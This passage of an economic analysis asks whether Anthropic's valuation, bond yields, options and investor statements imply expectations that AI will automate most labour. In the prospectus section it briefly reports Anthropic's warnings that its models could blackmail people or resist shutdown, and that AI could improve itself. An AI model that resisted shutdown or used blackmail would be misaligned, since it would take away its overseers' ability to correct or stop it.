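This reasoning explains Anthropic's early prices better than its recent ones. At $4 billion, a chance of well under 1% of an enormous success could justify the whole price. At $1.5 trillion, the shares have much less room to rise. For Beth's $100 trillion to be right at a 10% discount rate, Anthropic would have to be worth about $259 trillion in 2036. For a buyer who pays 15 times yearly cash flow, Anthropic would have to generate $17 trillion a year, almost five times what the high-capture lab earns.

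Beth's belief is therefore the least plausible of the three. If $20.8 trillion is the most that Anthropic could be worth today under automation, a buyer at the listing price can make at most 14 times their money. To justify that price without counting the ordinary business, they must give that best case at least a 7% chance, or 11% at the price on 4 December. They can still think automation is unlikely, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of it can no longer justify the whole price.

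A small chance of a very large gain may attract some buyers. Nicholas Barberis and Ming Huang argued in 2008 that investors who give small chances too much weight can push the price of lottery-like shares above their expected value. If such buyers help set a lab's price, that price will imply a higher chance of automation than a sober estimate from the same facts.

### Shares as insurance

People buy fire insurance even though premiums exceed the average payout, because money is worth more to them after a fire. A worker who might lose wages to AI could buy lab shares for the same reason.

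Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and sees a 10% chance that AI will cut that income to $20,000. An investment that pays $100 if this happens, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $10. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to the translator at the lower income, the translator would be willing to pay up to $30 for the investment. An observer who mistook that price for the expected value would conclude that the translator thought the chance was 30%.

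*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds this motive into a model of share prices. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, supplied a specification and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI's productivity. Total consumption then rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because AI shares pay the most when households are short of money, households bid up the price of those shares in advance.

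| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

A 1% yearly chance of automation is only about 10% over a decade, yet it doubles the price of AI shares relative to others. The insurance motive explains most of this price difference, and AI companies' faster dividend growth a small part.

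With Chen's inputs, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after a singularity. If that were true of Anthropic's shareholders, a price that seemed to imply a 10% chance of automation would mean they believed the chance was only about 3.4%.

The size of this effect depends on inputs that Chen chose, and the evidence for it is loose. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that faster earnings growth explains part of the gap. Shares also can't insure households against human extinction, so if a fifth of singularities cause it, the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Government payments to displaced workers would reduce the ratio further, because households would need less insurance.

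A more serious problem is that workers who fear automation may buy few of the shares. In Chen's model, households pay extra for listed AI shares because they cannot buy the private ones. Anthropic was private until November, so these workers can have done little to raise its price in May. They can buy its shares now, but those with the most to lose often have little to invest.

Wealthy shareholders may be in the opposite position, because automation could make their other investments more valuable. An investor whose wealth would double might value an extra dollar half as much as before, and would therefore pay less than the expected value for shares that do well in that future. If the share price implied a 10% chance of automation, such an investor would believe the chance was about 18%. Large investors bought most of Anthropic's shares, so the insurance motive is probably a weak reason to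 think that the price overstates the chance of automation they expect.

### Option prices and reactions to news

Option prices could help to tell Ahmed, Beth and Carla apart. A *call option* is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, so its value depends on how far the share might rise. *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that American exchanges planned to launch options on Anthropic on 23 November. Inquisitr reports that almost 500,000 contracts had been traded by noon the next day.

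Anthropic has about 17.9 billion shares on the fully diluted count, so a $2 trillion company is worth about $112 a share and a $10 trillion company about $559. Consider an option to buy a share at $300, which lasts until everyone knows which future has arrived. Leaving aside interest, the three buyers would value it as follows:

| Buyer | Value of one share | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | $84 | Nothing |
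| Beth | $84 | 1% × ($5,587 − $300) = $53 |
| Carla | $84 | 10% × ($559 − $300) = $26 |

They agree on the share but not on the option. Comparing options with slightly different fixed prices also gives a rough probability that the shares will rise above those prices. If the right to buy at $300 costs $4.00 and the right to buy at $310 costs $3.60, the first option costs 40 cents more and pays $10 more if the shares end above $310. This implies roughly a 4% chance of such a rise.

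Listed options usually expire within about three years, which is probably too soon to see whether AI automates most labour. But the share price could rise well before that happens if automation came to look more likely, so expensive options to buy at $300 would be some evidence for Beth's or Carla's view. They would not be conclusive, because very fast ordinary growth could also take the shares to $300, and people may buy options as insurance. Option prices also show how volatile traders expect the shares to be, so they could be used to repeat Pastor and Veronesi's check on Anthropic.

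Sudden news about AI's abilities would offer another test. Suppose a lab demonstrates an agent that runs an accounts department unaided. Forecasters raise the chance of automation from 10% to 12%, and Anthropic's value rises from $1.5 trillion to $1.65 trillion. If nothing else has changed, a two-point rise in the probability adds $150 billion, so Anthropic must be worth $7.5 trillion more with automation than without it. The original $1.5 trillion valuation then implies that the company is worth $750 billion without automation.

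Funding rounds are too far apart for this calculation. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled between its February and May rounds, so nobody can say how much of the rise in its valuation came from new beliefs about automation. Prices that change every minute are much more useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026) reports that contracts traded on the cryptocurrency market before the listing implied a value of about $1.7 trillion on 18 November. That was closer to the first day's closing value than the official offer price was, which suggests that even a small market can be informative.

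A leap in AI's abilities would also change the labs' ordinary sales and their position relative to one another. News from a rival helps separate these effects. If OpenAI announced the accounting agent and Anthropic's shares fell, investors would seem to worry mainly about Anthropic losing customers. If the shares rose, investors would seem to care more about growth in the whole market, though not necessarily about the automation of most labour. Researchers would need to study many such announcements, because shares that can fall 13% in a day for no clear reason will often move by chance when news arrives.

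## Check the inference against interest rates and other shares

The interest rate on government bonds should rise if investors in general expect AI to make people much richer soon, whichever lab wins and whoever keeps the profit. American government bonds paid about 3% a year above inflation in early December 2026. That is high by recent standards, but far below what we would see if most investors were confident of explosive growth.

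### How expected growth raises interest rates

The *real interest rate* is what a loan pays after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and a good reason to borrow. If most people feel that way, lenders become scarce and the rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. The standard formula is:

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected yearly growth of people's consumption. Impatience, ρ, is the extra return people want simply for waiting. The coefficient γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

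Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 2% yearly chance of extinction adds about two percentage points to the rate. Fear of a disaster that most people would survive lowers rates, since savings would be especially useful afterwards. We therefore couldn't tell from high rates whether investors expected abundance or extinction, but low rates are evidence against both.

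Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in an essay first posted in January 2023. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They used an extreme benchmark for transformative AI, which Halperin describes in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, to roughly 30% a year.

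Several earlier studies had found little connection between growth and interest rates, or even a negative one. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore compared longer-term real rates across countries, measuring them with inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation. Rates were higher where people expected faster growth, and also where growth was later faster. This supports the formula for ordinary differences between countries, but applying it to growth of 30% is a large extrapolation.

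Halperin still held this view in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. He thought rates ruled out a strong expectation of growth above 10% within the next decade, and perhaps the next two. But he conceded that growth of 5%, which would be astonishing for a rich country, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

### What a low rate leaves possible

The formula treats growth as certain, but investors may think fast growth is only possible. A bond's price then averages over the possible futures, and those with very fast growth add little to the average because a dollar is worth little in them. The table keeps ρ at 1% and γ at 1, and assumes growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 10%.

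| Chance of a jump to 10% growth | 10-year real rate, if the jump would come now | 30-year real rate, if it would come in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Certain | 11.0% | 8.3% |

A one-in-ten chance of an economic explosion in the mid-2030s would add only 0.3 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Ordinary news can move rates that much in days. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November. Low rates are therefore good evidence against the likelihood version of the claim, but weak evidence against the pricing-in version. Carla, the invented investor who gave Anthropic a 10% chance of profiting from automation, could buy both its shares and a 30-year bond without contradicting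 herself.

Automating most labour might also produce growth well below 10%. Suppose machines take over half of today's work during the next twenty years, and the people they replace find other jobs that are just as productive. Output would then roughly double, adding about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. If investors gave this a 50% chance, the ten-year real rate would rise from 3% to about 4.6%, which is noticeable but much smaller than the rise the 30% benchmark suggests.

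### Why yields rose in 2026

A bond's *yield* is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it is repaid. The US Treasury sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose yields measure the real interest rate directly. Ten-year TIPS yielded 1.94% at the January auction, according to TipsWatch's *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS* (2026). *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports that the yield had reached 2.95% by 3 December. Ordinary ten-year bonds paid 5.08%.

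Yields on 30-year TIPS have risen too. They reached 2.973% at an August auction, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). But they reached 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), which cautions that few of these bonds existed then and their yields swung widely. The internet boom of those years raised productivity without automating most labour. Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) infers from that period that real rates would be higher now if a lasting productivity boom were coming.

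The chance of automation that we infer from today's yields depends on what those yields would be without AI. With a 30-year real rate of 3% and a possible jump to 10% growth in ten years, the implied chance of the jump is zero if the rate would be 3% without AI, and 32% if it would be 2%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what caused the past year's rise in yields.

Government borrowing is the most likely cause of the rise in real yields. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) puts this year's American budget deficit at about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of output. It also reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) links the rise in real yields across major economies to both kinds of borrowing. Investors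 need a higher return to buy so many bonds.

Companies borrow to build data centres because they expect customers to pay for computing, so this part of the rise does reflect optimism about AI. But a company can expect enough customers to fill a data centre without expecting most workers to lose their jobs to AI.

Wars and trade policy also affect interest rates. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after the American "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and again after the war with Iran began. Higher expected inflation is a less likely explanation for the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September, since *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that most of that rise was in real rates.

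Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it has raised expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They consider inflation and deficits the main causes. A fifth of a one-point rise would be 0.2 points. With a 30-year real rate of 3%, that fits a 7% chance of the jump to 10% growth. It fits equally well with everyone being sure that growth will be 0.2 points faster, which would not require automating most labour.

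The economist Robin Brooks disputes even that much and blames deficits for high yields. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) compares national saving with investment and finds that the government's deficit is large by historical standards, while companies are running down their savings far less than they did in the technology bubble of the early 2000s. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) argues that if AI had been pushing up yields, they should have fallen when AI shares fell sharply in November, but they barely moved. The test is clever, but it rests on a single week, and an American election that week could have changed what investors expected of future deficits.

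Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, looked at a longer period. They estimated the *natural rate*, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but its changes in the three days around each major AI release up to the end of 2025 added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points across four measures. News about government budgets explained about 20% of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss gradual changes of mind about AI between releases, but the results don't support the idea that AI optimism had raised rates by the end of 2025.

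### Bond yields around AI releases

Christensen and Rudebusch took their release dates from *Pricing Transformative AI*, in which the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) had already found the same surprising fall. Andrews and Farboodi examined 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which five labs released major models. Government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. They concluded that the releases had led investors to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance, or both.

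The July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with changes in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. The falls were significant at the 5% level over 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after correcting for the many bonds tested, but not over 30 days on either side.

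In the new version, Andrews and Farboodi also separate the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on the website Metaculus moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. News of faster progress in AI therefore went with lower interest rates, whereas the formula predicts higher rates if AI makes everyone richer.

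In a simple model with γ at 2, each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, so all 30 would have cut it by about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and doubt the model's assumptions. They now conclude only that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously, and say they cannot tell from their data what those effects are. They also found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the releases.

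### Why automation might not raise rates

One explanation is that most people don't expect to share in the gains. For a clerk who expects to consume 2% less each year, the formula gives a real rate of −1%, so the clerk would save even at a small loss. If many workers expect the same, their saving can push rates down while total output grows rapidly. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

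Some evidence fits this explanation. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can run. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains more widely. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, says AI could lower real rates for some years because people will save as a precaution, even if it eventually raises growth.

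But Maresca's model is hard to reconcile with the labs' share prices. In it, the extra return that investors require from shares rises from 6% to over 20% a year. If Anthropic's buyers required a 20% return, the company would need annual revenue of about $6.6 trillion ten years from now to justify its listing price of $1.5 trillion, assuming a 25% margin and ignoring cash earned before then. Few people who expected the future Maresca models would pay that price.

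Economists also don't agree that unequal gains must lower rates. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who own more wealth when AI arrives will receive more of what it produces. Everyone then wants to own capital, so borrowers must offer much more to attract lenders, and one-year rates could rise to between 10% and 16%. Maresca has derived both very high and nearly zero rates from the prospect of automation, depending on how people compete for its benefits.

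New products could also weaken the link. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of today's goods, people who expected plenty later would save less now. But someone who expected AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing by 2045 might save more to afford it.

AI could also lower yields by making government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt and could lower ordinary yields by about 0.7 points. By this estimate, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points to produce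 the 0.09-point fall in yields that they measure over fifteen days around a release. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American government default, which should have fallen if safer debt were the main reason for lower yields.

A simpler possibility is that lab investors and bond investors disagree. American government debt has a market value of about $32 trillion, roughly nine times the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI at their early December prices. A fairly small group of optimists can therefore set the price of a lab, particularly a private one, without enough money to move interest rates.

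Anyone sure that bond investors are wrong could profit by betting against bonds. If the ten-year real rate rose from 3% to 11% tomorrow, a bond that makes a single payment in ten years would lose about 55% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. The bet is costly to hold if other investors take years to change their minds, which may be why believers in rapid automation prefer to buy lab shares. But large firms such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price invest in both labs and bonds. Unless their fund managers disagree with one another, the simplest explanation is that they consider explosive economic growth possible but unlikely.

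### Shares that automation would hurt

Interest rates can't show whether investors expect little automation or automation that benefits only a few people. Share prices can help, because different companies would lose out in each future. The table shows which way each price would most likely move if investors came to expect the future named at the top of the column.

| Price | Most labour automated, gains widely shared | Most labour automated, gains go to a few | AI is a useful tool for most workers |
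|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real yields | Rise sharply | Could fall | Rise slightly |
| Outsourcing companies' shares | Fall | Fall | Probably fall |
| Software companies' shares | Probably fall | Probably fall | Some fall, some rise |
| Consumer lenders' shares | Probably rise | Fall | Little change |

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons, including one for legal tasks, for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Shares in the information company Thomson Reuters fell about 16% on 3 February, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell about 20%. An index of Indian technology companies, many of which sell programming and office services to foreign clients, fell about 6% the next day.

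Investors evidently thought that AI threatened these companies' profits. But a 16% fall could mean that they were sure profits would be 16% lower, or that they saw a 16% chance of ruin. Law firms could cause either the lower profits or the ruin by switching to another supplier's software, while employing as many lawyers as before.

Shares in outsourcing companies are better evidence about labour, because these companies mainly sell their employees' time. Yet the whole Indian technology industry has revenue of about $280 billion a year, less than half a percent of the world's $62 trillion of labour income. Even if investors had expected AI to do all of that industry's work, they might not have expected it to do most of the world's work.

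### The Citrini scenario

Consumer lenders appear in the table because of an essay that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published on 22 February. The essay is written as if from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, which reduces consumer spending and pushes companies to cut costs by buying more AI. Output rises while workers' incomes collapse, which Citrini calls "ghost GDP". Unemployment passes 10%, and well-paid people start to miss mortgage payments.

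American shares fell the next day, including those of the payments and lending company American Express. Of the events described here, this fall comes closest to investors pricing in the automation of most labour with the gains going to a few. But the American government had announced new tariffs that weekend, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the essay.

Bond yields moved in the direction the scenario implies. The 30-year government bond yield reached its lowest level in a year, 4.632%, on 27 February, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). But investors often buy bonds when shares fall, whatever the reason, and the war with Iran began the next day, so we can't tell whether the effect would have lasted.

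Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply within days. It noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% over the past year. It also argued that replacing workers as fast as Citrini imagined would require so much computing that the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper again for many tasks. The job figures were good evidence that mass replacement had not begun, but they could not show what would happen by 2028. The argument about computing costs is stronger, at least while chips are scarce.

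Halperin's more basic objection was that if companies stop paying workers, the companies' owners receive that income and either spend or invest it. Total demand can still collapse if owners save much more than workers did, but the economist Alex Imas, cited in the Mercatus Center's interview, tried several models and found that this required extreme assumptions. Citrini's scenario is therefore better as a description of who would lose from automation than as a forecast of a slump.

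### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. None of these worries is about whether AI can do people's jobs.

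The bond market supports that reading. If investors had suddenly expected less growth from AI, real yields should have fallen, but they rose by nearly 0.3 points over the following ten days. This argument works only if gains from AI would be widely shared. If good news about AI lowers yields, as Andrews and Farboodi found, then bad news should perhaps raise them, and the rise would also fit a loss of faith in automation. Outsourcing and software shares could help decide between these explanations, because they should have recovered if investors had come to see AI as less of a threat to them.

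Share prices of chip companies and labs also moved in opposite directions. The main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., but Anthropic priced its shares above the proposed range midway through that slump and ended November well above the offer price. If investors had changed their minds about automation, both should have moved in the same direction. Investors may instead have decided that labs would keep more of the profit from AI and their suppliers less, although index funds' purchases of Anthropic shares could explain part of the difference.

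Higher real yields make it harder to attribute Anthropic's rise in value to low interest rates. Government bonds now pay about one percentage point more above inflation than they did in January. If investors add that point to the return they require from shares, raising it from 10% to 11%, the revenue needed to justify any given price goes up by nearly a quarter. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, thinks AI investment has helped to hold up the American stock market despite rising rates. Anthropic's buyers had a safe alternative that paid more than it had for most of the past two decades, so they must have become more optimistic about its profits or more willing to take risks.

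## Examine what investors say they are paying for

Labs, bankers and investors also explain in public why a lab's shares are worth buying. Their statements deserve more weight when they have more to lose by being wrong. A fund that buys at a high price loses money if its reasons are wrong. Buyers can sue a company that misstates a fact in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a share offering. A venture firm risks very little by publishing an optimistic essay, and a company risks only slightly more by overestimating its market in a sales pitch.

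### Markets of $30 trillion

The boldest claim about labour is also one of the easiest to make. A company's *total addressable market* is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every sale in a market it defines for itself. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from August that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion. Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could do, whereas a software company would usually start with what customers spend on software.

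An analyst can make such an estimate by going through occupations one by one. If a million accountants earn $80,000 each and a model could do half of their work, accounting adds $40 billion a year. Adding lawyers, engineers and call-centre staff soon brings the total to trillions.

Anthropic's $30 trillion figure is about 48% of the $62 trillion that the world's workers earned in 2025. It must be based on roughly what people now earn for the work, because at a fifth of human pay, $30 trillion would buy work that people would earn $150 trillion for, more than twice what all workers earn. So the pitch, taken literally, is that AI could do nearly half of all paid work.

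No lab would collect $30 trillion for doing this work. If AI costs a fifth of human pay, all of the work would bring in $6 trillion, and if OpenAI and Anthropic split half of that evenly, each would get about $1.5 trillion. That is close to the $1.47 trillion Anthropic needs in Peterson's main case to justify its May valuation. But a market estimate covers the work AI could do and doesn't predict how much customers will buy. Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2028 is about 0.65% of $30 trillion.

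Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compares Anthropic's figure with similar claims by Uber and SpaceX. Uber calculated its $6 trillion figure in 2019 by estimating the value of all travel by private car and public transport. In 2024, customers spent about $163 billion through Uber, less than 3% of that market, and Uber kept about $44 billion as revenue.

In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran calls market size a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. He describes the bankers' $22 trillion estimate of the market for xAI, SpaceX's AI business, as "more hallucination than estimate". xAI and Anthropic would be selling much the same work. Adding their two markets together gives $52 trillion, or 84% of the world's labour income, but that total counts much of the work twice.

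Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's figure absurd because the whole American economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. But Anthropic sells worldwide, and world output is nearly four times as large, which weakens his objection. The better objection is that the figure is based on AI work costing as much as human work.

Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professional investors will probably treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement. They will use Anthropic's contracts and planned products to make their own forecasts for about the next five years. Individual investors are more likely to take the number at face value. If Brunicki is right, the pitch is weak evidence of why large funds invested, though it reveals a lot about how Anthropic wants the public to see it.

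### What Anthropic put in its prospectus

Anthropic had to be more careful in its prospectus. American law lets buyers sue over a false statement of material fact in a share offering, and the legal protection for listed companies' forecasts does not cover a company's first offering. A company therefore has good reason to leave out numerical forecasts and describe the future in general terms.

Anthropic described the future in grand terms. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes its promise of an "age of miracles". *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a Reuters account of an earlier draft, in which Anthropic expected AI to transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet had. A court could not easily find such a sentence false, so Anthropic risked little by writing it. The sentence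 also doesn't specify what would happen to labour. Electricity changed how nearly everyone worked, but far more people have paid jobs now than before it arrived.

Anthropic was more specific about AI that improves itself. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine risk factors about safety in the October filing. Six concern the AI itself, and they include *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's report that Anthropic also warned its models could blackmail people or resist shutdown.

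These warnings are weaker evidence of Anthropic's expectations than they seem. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, but hardly for mentioning one that never came about, so lawyers tend to include anything plausible. Mowshowitz notes the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. This is better evidence, because a company has no legal reason to volunteer it and it could put buyers off. Even so, automating AI research would directly replace only a small number of very well-paid people. It might lead to the automation of most labour later, but an investor could expect AI research to be automated and still doubt that most other work would follow.

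Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to people other than investors. Job losses harm workers more directly than shareholders, so we'd expect Anthropic to say little about them in a document written for buyers of shares, whatever it believes about employment.

Gruber argues that the listing makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to build a superintelligence that will take over the world. This is an extreme form of the necessity version of the claim, and Gruber gives no calculation for it. Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion using a forecast that doesn't include superintelligence. Anthropic's spending also suggests that it expects to compete for customers in the usual way. Garfinkle reports that it spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of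 2026, nearly a fifth of its revenue.

### Investors who name labour and investors who name software

SoftBank comes closest to the likelihood version of the claim. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, said in 2024 that AI ten thousand times smarter than people could exist within about ten years. In 2025 he estimated that replacing one employee would take about a thousand AI agents, and said that his companies would soon stop using human programmers. Someone who believes this almost certainly thinks that machines will be able to do most work.

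About a quarter of the money OpenAI raised at its $852 billion valuation came from an investor who openly expects superintelligence. Son's SoftBank bought $30 billion of the $122 billion round. An investment that large shows that Son is sincere, but he could still be wrong. He also put billions of dollars into the office-rental company WeWork, which went bankrupt in 2023. SoftBank also has other business with OpenAI, including a joint venture to sell OpenAI's products in Japan.

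Some venture firms make a more limited claim about labour. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia, an early OpenAI investor, argued in 2024 that AI companies sell work, whereas earlier companies sold software. A law firm that used to buy a program for its lawyers might now buy finished contracts. On this view, AI companies compete for the trillions of dollars that customers spend on services. Nolan quotes Brunicki making the same argument about the programming Claude does.

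"AI sells work" is a much weaker claim than "AI will do most work". Foundation Capital, another venture firm, estimated in 2024 that turning services into software was a $4.6 trillion opportunity, or about 7% of the world's labour income. The estimate counted both office workers' salaries and outsourced services. Sequoia's argument was also mainly about startups that build products on the labs' models. If those startups sell the finished work, the lab gets only what they pay for the model. Brunicki thinks even this income could fall as companies adopt specialised models built on cheaper open ones.

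Two of Anthropic's earlier backers explained their investments in more ordinary terms, Bessemer Venture Partners in October 2024 and Lightspeed Venture Partners in March 2025, when it led a $3.5 billion round. According to Peterson, both stressed adoption by businesses and complex tasks that involve AI agents. He also cites a 2023 essay by Sequoia's Dan Roberts about compounding investment in intelligence, which is closer to the idea of AI that improves itself.

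The Bessemer and Lightspeed statements are poor evidence of what investors believed when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. Lightspeed's round valued it at $61.5 billion. If Peterson's results are scaled down in proportion, Anthropic would have needed between $25 billion and $94 billion of revenue in ten years to justify that price, and its run rate was already roughly $81 billion in October 2026. An investor didn't need to expect most labour to be automated to pay that price. Someone who invested in November, at 25 times that valuation, was making a different bet, even if they gave similar reasons.

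More recent optimists have often talked about software too. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who thinks "we are so early" because businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Damodaran's forecast for Anthropic, close to $1 trillion in 2036, would be two thirds of that. If software spending grew by 10% a year, it would reach about $3.9 trillion by then, and Anthropic would need a quarter of it to meet the forecast. That is possible, but no software company has ever had such a large share. Investors who mention only software budgets are either very confident in Anthropic or expect some of the money to come from budgets for staff.

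The two groups are therefore hard to separate. An "agent that handles complex workflows" may do what an employee used to do, and an investor who hopes to sell such agents has little reason to advertise the job losses. Venture firms also have a reason to exaggerate the size of the market, since doing so helps them attract startups and raise their next fund. Peterson adds that the labs announced several of their business plans only after investors had agreed on a price. Public statements show which arguments investors were willing to make, but we can't infer from them which argument led investors to invest.

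### How bankers and investors set the price

Negotiations over a price are better evidence, because money depends on them. Wang, in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, describes how bankers and investors were valuing Anthropic in August. They multiplied its forecast revenue for 2028 by a number they chose partly by looking at similar companies, and nobody in Wang's account started from the world's wage bill. Looking two years ahead is unusual, but backers of the chip company Cerebras had done the same, and projections for SpaceX went as far as 2029.

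Damodaran distinguishes between *valuing* a company and *pricing* it. To value a company, an investor estimates the cash it will produce and how risky that cash is. To price it, the investor finds out what people are paying for similar companies and adjusts for the differences. He argued in 2016 that venture capitalists mostly price companies, because their profit depends on what the next buyer will pay.

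With the 2028 forecast, the calculation takes two steps. Suppose Anthropic earns $195 billion of revenue in 2028 and investors require 15% a year until then. The buyer has only to guess the revenue multiple at the end of 2028:

| Revenue multiple at the end of 2028 | Anthropic's value then | Value in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.98tn | $0.74tn |
| 7 | $1.37tn | $1.03tn |
| 10 | $1.95tn | $1.47tn |
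| 15 | $2.93tn | $2.21tn |
| 20 | $3.90tn | $2.95tn |

A multiple of ten gives almost exactly the listing price, and 15 gives the market price on 4 December. Even seven, an ordinary multiple for software companies, gives slightly more than the May valuation. A fund manager could fill in this table and buy the shares without thinking about 2036.

The comparison companies made high prices easy to defend. Wang lists Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and both SpaceX and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, at 41.6 times. If Anthropic's revenue grows by another $5.4 billion in the fourth quarter, the company will take in about $56 billion in 2026. At Cloudflare's multiple, it would then be worth $2.3 trillion, so bankers who chose these three companies could present a $2 trillion valuation as a discount.

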